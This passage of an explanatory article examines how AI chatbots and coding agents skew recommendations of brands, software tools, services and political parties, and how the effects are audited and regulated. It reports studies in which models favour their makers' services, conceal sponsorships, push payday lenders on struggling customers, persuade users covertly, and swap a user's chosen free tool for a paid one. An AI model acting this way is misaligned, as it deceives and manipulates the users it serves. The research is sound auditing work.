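An earlier study, published in January 2026, compared whole lists of brands. SparkToro, which sells audience research to marketers, ran it with Gumshoe, a startup that sells software for tracking brands in AI answers. According to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*, 600 volunteers put 12 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times. The chance that two answers to the same question listed the same brands was below 1 in 100, and the chance that the order also matched was about 1 in 1,000. Some answers named two or three options and others ten or more, so two answers could agree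 on every leading brand and still count as different.

### How can the shares be steady?

Suppose a model knows 13 headphone brands. It includes each of three leading brands in 90% of its answers and each of the other ten in 30%, and each inclusion is independent of the rest. An average answer then names about six brands. Two answers agree on a brand if both include it or both leave it out, which happens 82% of the time for a leading brand and 58% for any other. The chance that they agree on all 13 is

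$$0.82^3 \times 0.58^{10} \approx 0.0024$$

or about 1 in 420. The average overlap between two lists is about 0.4, close to the figure for AI Overviews. But over many answers, each leading brand's share will stay close to 90%.

SparkToro and Gumshoe asked 142 people to write their own request for headphones for a traveling relative, and almost no two requests looked alike. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple still appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers. Concentration depends on the market. Answers about cloud computing providers nearly always included the same leading companies, while answers about science fiction novels were spread across hundreds of titles.

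In SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), a webinar about the study, co-founder Rand Fishkin says ChatGPT named one cancer hospital, City of Hope, in 69 of 71 answers but put it first in only about a third of them. He concludes that a brand's share of answers is worth tracking and that its rank is random. The second conclusion is less well supported than the first, because if ChatGPT listed six hospitals in random order, each would come first only about a sixth of the time. Coming first in a third of answers could therefore reflect a real preference.

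Both conclusions suit Gumshoe, which sells this kind of percentage while some of its competitors sell rankings. Fishkin said in the webinar that SparkToro had no stake in the result, but he also presented a new SparkToro feature that suggests questions for companies to track. On the other hand, he had expected tracking to prove pointless, and the two companies published their raw data.

Brands' shares can also stay steady for months. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) put 250 questions about five industries, from business software to online shopping, to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and the search-based system Perplexity. Each system answered every question five times in February and five times in September. The 50 tracked brands ranked in nearly the same order by share in both months, with a rank correlation of 0.994 (1 would mean an identical order). For 204 of the 250 questions,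 at least one tracked brand appeared in 80% or more of the February answers.

The second figure is somewhat inflated, because 55 of the questions named one or more of the tracked brands. The correlation mostly shows that the same model gives similar answers over time, since Żatuchin requested the same model versions both times. (Żatuchin works for a company called Rankfor.AI as well as a university.) The three systems often differed in which brand they named most frequently. In September, they agreed on that brand for 61% of the questions.

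*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) describes how many repeats a brand audit needs as a largely unanswered question. For a single prompt, ordinary sampling theory gives a rough guide. If a brand's true share is 60%, an auditor needs about 92 answers for a 95% chance of measuring it to within ten percentage points, and about 370 to get within five. The Maastricht team's three repeats are enough to show that lists change, but too few to measure a brand's share of the answers to one question.

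### Do famous brands win?

A brand can have a large share because its products are good or because the model has seen its name more often. *Incumbent Advantage*, mentioned earlier, tests these explanations separately. Models chose among ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash chose the real brand in all 670 trials. With no preference, they would have chosen it in about 67.

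This advantage shrank quickly once the products differed. An invented brand rated only 0.1 stars higher won 64% of the time, and *Incumbent Advantage* estimates that a price cut of about 7% would let it win half the time. But the models varied a lot. With the same 0.1-star difference, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini but only 22% with Claude.

In a larger test, price, ratings and reviews explained 82% of the variation in how the models ranked products, and brand explained only 1.2%. Those percentages partly reflect the experiment's design, because some products were plainly better than others. Among products of medium quality, the real brand had an average rank of 1.5 and the invented brands averaged 5.6. Fame would therefore matter most in markets where products are nearly the same, which may include skincare.

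An invented brand is also an extreme case, because the model has never seen its name. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines competition among real brands. The researchers asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands in each of five categories. They made each request 40 times per model, with web search off.

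DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in all 240 lists of cordless drills. Each list was limited to five brands, so Craftsman and Black+Decker never appeared. DeWalt consistently ranked highest, which is further evidence that order isn't always random. L.L.Bean never appeared among hiking jackets, and neither Braun nor Philips appeared among coffee makers. These lists varied much less than SparkToro's, probably because the prompt fixed the format and maximum length, and the models had no search results that could change between requests.

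Malthouse and colleagues found little sign that models simply favour popular brands. They measured popularity with survey data on how readily consumers think of a brand. Among cruise lines, Viking scored 70 and did well in the recommendations, while Disney scored 111 and almost never appeared. For drills and jackets, the models tended to favour expensive brands over mass-market ones.

The best predictor of a brand's prominence was how often people searched for it on Google, followed by how much they discussed it online. Advertising spending added almost nothing to the prediction once the researchers accounted for the other measures. Search interest is a kind of popularity, so the finding of little popularity bias depends on how popularity is measured. The correlations also can't show whether searches lead to recommendations or something else causes both.

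The models had information about the brands they left out. When requests described a realistic buyer, such as a hobbyist who builds things at weekends, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4%. When requests used phrases from the brands' marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% and 88.5%. The models therefore tend to list L.L.Bean for customers who already know what is distinctive about it, but rarely for those who only know that they need a jacket.

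*Incumbent Advantage* shows that a model picks a recognised name over an unknown one when it has no other information about them. Malthouse and colleagues show that a well-known name can still be left out of a model's answers when its competitors are also well known.

### Which tools do coding agents install?

A shopper who gets a list still has to choose from it, but a coding agent (an AI system that writes and changes software for a developer) can make the choice and act on it.

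Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 2,430 requests such as "add user authentication" across four new software projects, without naming a tool. GitHub Actions, which tests and releases software automatically, was the main pick in 152 of the 162 answers in its category that made a clear choice. For payments, Claude Code picked Stripe in 64 of 70 such answers. In the other six, it built a mock payment screen.

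Economists measure this kind of dominance with a concentration index, the sum of the squared shares:

$$C = \sum_i s_i^2$$

For payments, the index is 0.914² + 0.086², or about 0.84. The earlier survey comparison used the same sum to measure how often two answers match. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular options that would produce the same concentration.

| Type of tool | Share of Claude Code's picks | Index | Equally popular options |
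|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and release | GitHub Actions 94%, Vercel 6% | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| Payments | Stripe 91%, built by the agent 9% | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| Managing an app's data on screen | Zustand 65%, TanStack Query 19%, React Context 16% | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Installing code packages | pnpm 56%, npm 23%, Bun 20%, Yarn 1% | 0.41 | 2.4 |

The index for payments counts the agent's own work as a competitor. If it counted only actual payment companies, it would be 1, because Stripe took every one of those picks. The index is also less informative for lists. The same five drill brands appeared in every list, so they have equal shares and an index of only 0.20, even though no other brand was recommended.

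Installing a tool helps its supplier more than listing it as an option, because replacing an installed tool takes work. In the payments test, Claude Code mentioned Lemon Squeezy as a second choice 14 times, Paddle 12 times and PayPal 10 times, but never picked any of them first. If the developer were choosing from a list, those companies would have some chance of winning the customer. Once an agent has written a shop's checkout code for Stripe, the developer has to rewrite that code to use another company, and Stripe can earn a fee on every sale.

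Ong and Vikati assume that when Claude Code chooses a tool, "the tool it picks is the tool that ships", but their study included no developers who could have objected. Claude Code also made no clear choice in 15% of its answers, often because it first asked a question or requested permission.

An agent has fewer chances to choose suppliers in a project that already exists. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined coding agents' proposed changes to software projects and found that only 1.3% of the changes added a new dependency, meaning outside software the project relies on. The agents used 3,988 packages across 7,888 proposed changes, which the study contrasts with the narrow preferences that earlier research found in small, self-contained tasks. But those packages did many jobs, so the variety doesn't rule out a single dominant choice for any one job, such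 as payments.

New models can also change the shares abruptly. For database tools in one project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma 79% of the time and Drizzle, a newer competitor, 21%. Claude Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle every time. That is a large shift, even with only about 15 picks per model. In programming, the tools picked most are often the currently fashionable ones rather than the oldest. Redux, long a popular way to manage an app's data, was never the main pick in 88 answers.

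Amplifying, which published the study, benefits if software companies worry about the agents' picks, because it describes those picks to them as "competitive intelligence" and offers them advice on getting chosen. Claude identified the main tool in its own answers, and a manual check of 50 answers found it was right about 85% of the time. Errors at that rate could change the smaller shares but are unlikely to explain Stripe's lead. Amplifying has published the data for others to check.

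### Do models favour their makers' services?

Many AI companies or their partners also sell services that programs use. A model that favored those services would benefit the company twice, when a developer pays for the model and again when the finished program uses the service.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to write programs for 30 purposes that call for outside services or code. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when all providers have equal shares and approaches 1 when one provider has nearly everything. The median index was 0.80, and Google and Amazon were the most commonly favoured providers. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its speech recognition programs. DeepSeek is a separate Chinese company, so a bias towards the model maker's own products can't explain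 that preference.

Models sometimes replaced a supplier the user had already chosen. A researcher asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug in a program that used Dragonfly, a speech tool that is free to use. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid service, while GPT-3.5 fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly. A developer who didn't read the new code closely might not notice the change until they were billed.

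If all models favour Google's services, a Google model that chooses them isn't necessarily favouring its own company. To account for this, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, used models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI as controls, because those companies have no known ties to the services tested. The researchers took the rate at which a company's own models chose its services and subtracted the rate at which the controls chose them. For example, if a Google model chose Google for 60% of programs and the controls did so for 50%, the bias would be ten percentage points.

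Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias towards their own maker's or partner's services when they wrote single programs. The largest bias was 18.8 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it rose to 39.2 points when the model built ten-file projects as an agent. All seven models tested this way favoured their maker's or partner's services. Showing the models a list of alternatives reduced the bias for some and increased it for others.

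Models also tended to keep using the supplier they chose for a project's first file. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google for the first file, Google's share of later files that did unrelated jobs was 90%. That doesn't prove that the first choice caused the later ones, since a model that usually chooses Google may do so regardless of the first file. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus provides better evidence, because it chose Alibaba for only 4.5% of first files, but when it did, Alibaba's share of the later files was 78%. However, that result comes from only about nine projects.

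Catal and colleagues say that their results aren't evidence of intent. A company may simply train its models on more of its own documentation. The comparison with other models is fairly convincing evidence of a link between who makes a model and what it recommends, but it doesn't show why the link exists.

The evidence on products that AI companies have bought is weaker. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compares 1,452 picks by OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. OpenAI had bought Statsig, a tool for testing new features, and Codex chose it in 27% of 75 answers while Claude Code never did. Anthropic had bought Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, and Claude Code chose it in 63% of 30 answers, compared with 13% for Codex.

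Amplifying calls these gaps correlational. The gap was similar for Cloudflare's service for running programs close to their users, which Codex chose 49% of the time and Claude Code 9%, although OpenAI doesn't own Cloudflare. The two agents' most common choice was the same in seven of the 12 categories, but in six of those it was to build the tool from scratch, so no supplier gained.

### Which websites benefit?

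When a chatbot searches the web, the sites it displays also gain an audience. In the Maastricht audit, news and product-review sites made up 57% of the websites displayed with ChatGPT's answers. AI Overviews relied more on public discussion and video. Of its answers that showed sources, 35% included Reddit and 30% included YouTube. ChatGPT and Gemini had on average only 5% of their displayed websites in common for the same question.

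No small group of websites dominated. The ten most common made up 18% to 24% of appearances, depending on the service. Appearing in the search results also didn't guarantee a citation. Through ChatGPT's API, a search returned 37 pages on average, and the answer cited about three. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues couldn't tell which pages, if any, had affected the recommendations.

Their results also suggest caution about studies that use APIs, as most of the brand and coding studies here do. When asked the same question, ChatGPT's website and API shared 12% of their sources, and Gemini's shared 15%. ChatGPT's API showed manufacturers' sites more often, while its website showed more technology publishers.

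A small test in *Incumbent Advantage* shows how much retrieval could matter for suppliers. A search program ranked the ten skincare products by how closely their descriptions matched the request, and placed the real brand near the bottom. The model never recommended the real brand when the program passed on only the top five products, but always did when it passed on all ten. The test shows that a page's wording can cancel out a brand's fame, but commercial search systems are more complicated, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

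The advantage for well-documented tools is harder to establish. Ong and Vikati think training data shapes a model's picks, since newer models choose newer tools, but they can't separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in that data. Some of the concentration may also reflect good advice. In one example, Claude Code recommended GitHub Actions because the project was already on GitHub. None of these studies compared the models' picks with what experienced developers would choose for the same projects, which would be necessary to show that Stripe's 91% is too high.

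## Who can skew the distribution on purpose, and what limits them?

The audits of parties and products found large skews, but none showed that anyone intended them. A chatbot's developer, its advertisers, the sellers it might recommend and the governments that regulate or buy it all have reasons to want a particular skew, and each can influence a different part of the system.

### Who can change what?

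The developer can change almost everything. It chooses the training data, the raters and β, and it writes the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. The system prompt is the quickest to change. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to its prompt. Users noticed quickly because the replies were out of place. They would probably not have noticed a change that raised one brand's recommendation share from 50% to 55%.

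A company, such as a travel site, that builds on another firm's model can also write a system prompt, but it usually has little control over how the model is trained.

Developers have their own products to promote, and Catal and colleagues' results, described above, link a model's developer to the services the model picks. *The Quiet Bundling* reports a similar pattern when coding agents choose which company's AI a program will use. Claude chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's essentially every time. When the prompt described the rival as the better option, Codex mostly switched but Claude did not. Neither study shows that the developers skewed these choices on purpose.

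Advertisers buy space near the answer. Sellers write the web pages and product descriptions that a model reads while it answers, and they don't need the developer's permission.

Governments can skew a model's answers through its developer. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for instance, require services to uphold "core socialist values". *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) recommends regular audits to detect state intervention, along with better ways to tell whether a bias comes from a model's safety rules or its training data.

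### Advertisements beside the answer

A labelled advertisement below an answer gets a supplier attention without changing what the model recommends. A payment that changed the answer would be a different matter. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a shift in the output distribution. For a product x and a given user and situation, it is

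$$P(x \mid \text{intervention}) - P(x \mid \text{no intervention})$$

If a model recommends a shoe in 50% of answers without a sponsor and 55% with one, the influence is five percentage points.

Company documents describe advertising that mostly stays outside the answer. The table draws on the documents that Qiu and Mei collected up to May 2026 and those cited in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026).

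| Service | Where advertisements appear | What the company matches them to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer | The conversation and, for personalised ads, past chats and responses to earlier ads |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer, with a note linking the ad to the conversation | The whole conversation in that session |
| Google AI Overviews | Above or below the overview and, in some markets, inside it | The search query and the generated answer |

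ChatGPT's advertisers bid in an auction that also considers relevance, and pay per thousand views or per click. Google and Microsoft fill their ad space with ads from existing campaigns. In August 2026, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's ads to 31 European markets. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a study that found ChatGPT's ads most often alongside requests for product recommendations, in 10% to 14% of sessions.

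People on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans may see ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, they can avoid ads by paying for a Plus or Pro plan, and Free users can also opt out by accepting fewer messages a day. OpenAI promises that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". Anthropic has said that Claude will not carry ads.

Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (*Ads for Agents*, 2026) know of only one audit of advertisements in a working chatbot. It found that ChatGPT does show them separately, below the reply. This doesn't establish that the answers are independent of the advertising. To test that, an auditor could compare a brand's share of recommendations before and after it starts to advertise.

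Some designs would make the promise easier to keep. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model write its full answer first. An auction then places finished, labelled advertisements between the paragraphs without changing the model's sentences or their order, so bids can't affect the answer's wording.

Other researchers have designed auctions in which advertisers bid to influence the next token, which would amount to selling the output distribution. Qiu and Mei found no working product with a publicly documented auction for placing sponsored content in generated text.

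### What if a model is told to favour a sponsor?

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when a company asks them to favour its sponsors. The models played a booking assistant for a travel site that earned extra commission from a few airlines. In the system prompt, the company suggested prioritising those airlines but didn't require it. A customer then asked for help choosing between two flights from New York to Mumbai, and the sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the other. The sponsors changed at random, so a preference for a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

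Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway and, if so, whether it concealed the sponsorship. The table gives results for five of the newer models, averaged over customer and prompt types.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Concealed the sponsorship when it raised that flight unasked |
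|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude recommended the sponsor least often. It never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, whereas Grok did so about 95% of the time. But when Claude raised the sponsored flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. None of the models gave false information about either flight, so a customer could not discover an undisclosed sponsorship by checking the statements in a reply.

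The models also recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%). The two flights were otherwise comparable, so being able to afford the more expensive one was not a good reason to recommend it.

Telling models to put the customer first did not reliably help. Most moved in that direction, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time when the system prompt told them to act only for the customer. A company that adds such an instruction therefore has to test whether it works.

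These rates measure how often models follow a request from the business that deploys them. They aren't evidence that ChatGPT or any other chatbot carries such instructions. The test also made the better choice unusually clear, since price was almost the only difference between the flights. With two running shoes that differ in price, weight and comfort, a model could favour the sponsor without giving a recommendation that anyone would call wrong.

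### Can users undo the effect?

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on 12 models. Ten were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%.

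The general finding is more reliable than the exact percentages, which depend heavily on how researchers score the replies. Both studies used GPT-4o to judge which flight a reply recommended. When Maier and colleagues gave the open-weight models' replies to two other judge models, the rate rose from 47% to 65% with one and 71% with the other. An early version of their software cut the judge off before it could answer, which produced a rate of 4.7%.

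Maier and colleagues then added a short request to the customer's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1% for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI models.

The paper's title attributes the reduction to the table, but the request also told the model to choose by price. Another request that mentioned price but had no table cut the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%, so the price rule probably caused most of the reduction. Nobody tested the table without the price rule. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, leaving the rates at 20% and 17%.

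The remedy suits flights because a customer can state the right rule in a few words. Someone asking for the best running shoe usually doesn't know what rule to give, and may have no reason to suspect they need one.

Both studies also tested a harmful sponsor. A customer in financial trouble asked for advice from a model whose system prompt promoted payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans. In Wu and colleagues' test, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in at most 1% of replies, while the other nine models in the comparison did so in at least 60%. Maier and colleagues report rates of 96% for the open-weight models and 100% for the OpenAI models.

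The second pair of figures is less reliable because Maier and colleagues searched for phrases such as "payday loan" and counted any reply that contained one, even if the reply was warning against the product. They read 30 replies and put the resulting error below 2%, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 10% even if none of the 30 had been a warning.

### How do sellers reach the answer?

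Sellers can influence a model through the text it reads. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures this influence as the price increase that a marketing phrase can offset. If a product with a "bestseller" label were chosen as often at $105 as it was at $100 without the label, the label would be worth 5%. The models tested as shoppers responded to only some phrases, and their responses only partly matched people's. Some phrases worked on several models, so a seller who finds a phrase that works on one may gain recommendations from others too.

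Sellers can now hand this work to AI. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI agents acted for ten competing sellers of software tools, and Claude Code and Codex made 166,320 choices among the tools over many rounds. The paper reports that the sellers' agents spontaneously took up this kind of optimisation and distorted the market.

The platform that arranges the products can also influence what AI shoppers choose, and its interests may coincide with the sellers'. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes how both could benefit from a bias without any agreement. If a platform sells the top position to the highest bidder and AI shoppers tend to pick the first product, the winning seller gains sales and the platform gains revenue, even if neither knows about the bias.

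*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that a product's position in a list affected an AI shopping agent's final choice mainly when the agent was set to reason less. Agents were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list. A developer that shortens its agent's reasoning to save money may therefore make the top position more valuable to advertisers.

Some sellers' payments already affect the text that agents read. Many agents connect to outside services, such as a shop's product search, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Pouryousef and colleagues checked 101,363 publicly accessible MCP services in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising or affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission, on 579 of them (0.57%). Many more services require a login and were not tested.

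Of the 6,499 paid items that the services returned, 9.3% carried an explicit label such as "sponsored". The items also changed when a query expressed an intention to buy. A reader can discount a labelled advertisement below an answer, but here the model reads the paid item first and may present it as its own recommendation. The model might also omit an item's label. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard marker that the user's software would display whatever the model wrote.

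### Why is a small shift hard to prove?

Suppose a model recommends either of two good running shoes, and its developer secretly raises the first shoe's share from 50% to 55%. An answer that names the first shoe is only 1.1 times as likely after the change as before, so it is almost no evidence of the change. Reading the answer more closely won't help, because the model often gave the same answer before.

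An auditor has to compare many answers from before and after. For two shares p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed from each period is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. For 50% and 55%, the auditor needs 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560, answers from each period. With 100 from each, the chance of detecting the shift would be about 11%.

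Because the difference is squared, smaller shifts take far more answers to detect. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385 answers from each period, while detecting one to 51% takes about 39,000. If a million people ask the question in a week, that one-point rise still gives the first shoe 10,000 extra recommendations.

Collecting the answers may be the easiest part of an audit. An outside auditor can't question last month's chatbot, so someone must have measured the brand's share before the change, but the developer can run both versions side by side at any time. The calculation also covers only one wording of the question. An auditor who tracks 100 brands at the 5% significance level should expect about five false alarms even if no brand's share has changed.

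Even a clear shift isn't enough to identify its cause, because new training data or different search results could produce the same five-point shift as a secret payment. Proof of intent would have to come from system prompts, contracts or staff, which outsiders can rarely get access to without legal powers.

### Which rules cover a skewed distribution?

Most existing rules and tests examine individual answers, advertisements or documents, so a skew in the overall shares can escape them.

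| Rule or test | What it examines | Does it cover shares of answers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, duties for very large services | Risks from the service as a whole | It can, but it sets no limits on shares |
| Consumer law on hidden advertising | Whether a message misleads people about who paid for it | Only if payment caused the skew |
| US order on neutrality in purchased AI | The developer's intentions and documents | Not directly |
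| OpenAI's political bias test | One reply at a time | No |
| Anthropic's political bias test | Pairs of replies to opposing requests | No |

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, this requires OpenAI to address systemic risks, including risks to online shoppers, to accept independent audits, and to give researchers access to data. The Act also counts harm to elections as a systemic risk. These duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company, around the end of December 2026.

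This rule is the best suited of these to a skewed distribution, because a 5-point shift matters only across the whole service. Access to data could also give auditors the earlier measurements they lack. But the Act doesn't define how large a skew is too large, and OpenAI makes the first assessment of its own risks.

Consumer law's advertising rules cover a skew only if someone paid for it. In a policy that Xu and colleagues quote, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers advertising deceptive if it misleads people into believing that it is "independent, impartial", or not from the advertiser. EU law on unfair commercial practices also covers misleading advertising. Wu and colleagues point to a 2020 FTC complaint about a supposedly objective ranking that depended on payment. A secretly sponsored chatbot would do something similar, but its paid preference may show up only over thousands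 of conversations, while a ranking stays on a page where investigators can find it.

President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) requires the language models that US federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Their developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts and to obtain documents about how a model works and a way for users to report bad answers.

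A user can report an offensive answer, but can't report what share of a million answers goes to one party. The ban on intentional bias also doesn't cover accidental skews from training data or preference tuning. And the order gives a government influence over what counts as neutral. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma, but gives no example from the political right. A developer that adjusts its main model to win federal contracts could change the answers everyone else receives.

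The companies' own tests are more detailed. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political angles. A model graded each reply for faults such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. But this estimate counts only replies with visible faults, and a distribution can be skewed even when no single reply has one.

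Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue for a Democratic policy and another to argue for the Republican alternative. A grader checked whether the model helped equally well with both, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 94% of pairs. Comparing the two replies can reveal that a model helps one side and refuses the other, which grading each reply separately might miss.

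Neither test measures how often a model recommends each party. A chatbot could do well on both while politely sending nearly every right-wing Dutch voter to the PVV and nearly every left-wing one to GroenLinks-PvdA.

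## Do skewed answers change what people think, buy and write?

A high recommendation share helps a party or supplier only if people act on what they read. In experiments, chatbots instructed to promote a book or argue a political case changed many people's choices. The evidence is much weaker for chatbots that lean one way without being told to.

### Choosing a promoted book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one of 5,495 books to receive. Some used a search engine, and the rest talked to a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers chose a fifth of the books at random to promote. If promotion had no effect, participants would have picked one of these about 20% of the time.

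| What participants used | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, promoted books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, promoted books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

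Participants who noticed a bias named the books they thought the system favoured. Their detection score was the share of those books that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Moving from search to chat made little difference, but the rate more than doubled when models were instructed to persuade. These models wrote roughly 67 more words about a promoted book than about a rival, and often attached warnings to the rivals.

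The labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. They may still help, because the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about 12 points. The researchers also ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants.

After choosing a book, participants could swap it for a dollar, and between 61% and 70% of each group did. Because the groups didn't differ significantly, Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction. But since most participants took the dollar, they probably valued their book at less than that and had little reason to resist a suggestion. Someone spending $800 of their own money on a laptop might be harder to steer.

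The chatbot with neutral descriptions is the closest match to an unintended skew. Its promoted books did about seven points better than chance just by appearing first. But participants could still see the other books, and a brand that a chatbot never mentions could lose more than one it lists second.

### Political opinions

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which 299 Democrats and Republicans each played a mayor dividing up a city budget. Participants discussed their plans with a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had secretly made liberal, conservative or neutral. Democrats who got the conservative version moved 5.7% of the budget out of education and added 5.5% to veterans' services. Republicans who got the liberal version added 5.0% to education and cut public safety by 6.6%. Participants who noticed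 the slant were no less affected by it.

In earlier experiments, slanted autocomplete suggestions sometimes influenced people and sometimes did not. Fisher and colleagues cite two of these studies from 2023, one by Jakesch and colleagues and one by Wambsganss and colleagues.

Fisher and colleagues created the slant with an instruction. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's ordinary lean is enough to change people's answers. They measured the political lean of 43 models on a range of issues, then had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For most proposals, participants first spent three minutes discussing it with a model that leaned left or right on that issue. Telling the model to argue its side raised its effect on participants' answers by 10.6 percentage points.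 Without that instruction, the estimated effect was essentially zero (−0.2 points).

The study's margin of error allows for an effect of about 1.4 points, by a rough conversion of its figures. The result therefore rules out a large effect from an ordinary lean, but not an effect that could matter in a close election.

A model's lean may also rarely show in a short conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues took 883 political questions that users had asked ChatGPT and compared the original replies with those of five other models. A panel of AI judges rated between 64% and 81% of each model's replies as neutral.

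Comparing left-leaning with right-leaning models can't reveal an influence that all models share. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans either discussed policy proposals with one of six models or, as a control, chatted about travel. None of the models had instructions to persuade. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who discussed policy changed their answers by an average of 0.94 points on American political issues and 1.30 points on rules for chatbots. These averages count changes in either direction and include people who simply answered differently the second time. The six models had similar effects, with no significant overall difference.

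Ordinary conversations changed views here, unlike in Aldahoul and colleagues' study, because they lasted about ten minutes instead of three and many of the proposals were less familiar than gun control or taxes.

Hewitt and colleagues regard the influence as broadly healthy, because opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens study balanced material and question experts. But unlike those polls, the chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer. If every model shifts opinions in the same direction, people can't correct for one chatbot's influence by asking another.

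### From opinions to votes

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on voting intentions. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. According to a summary of the study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

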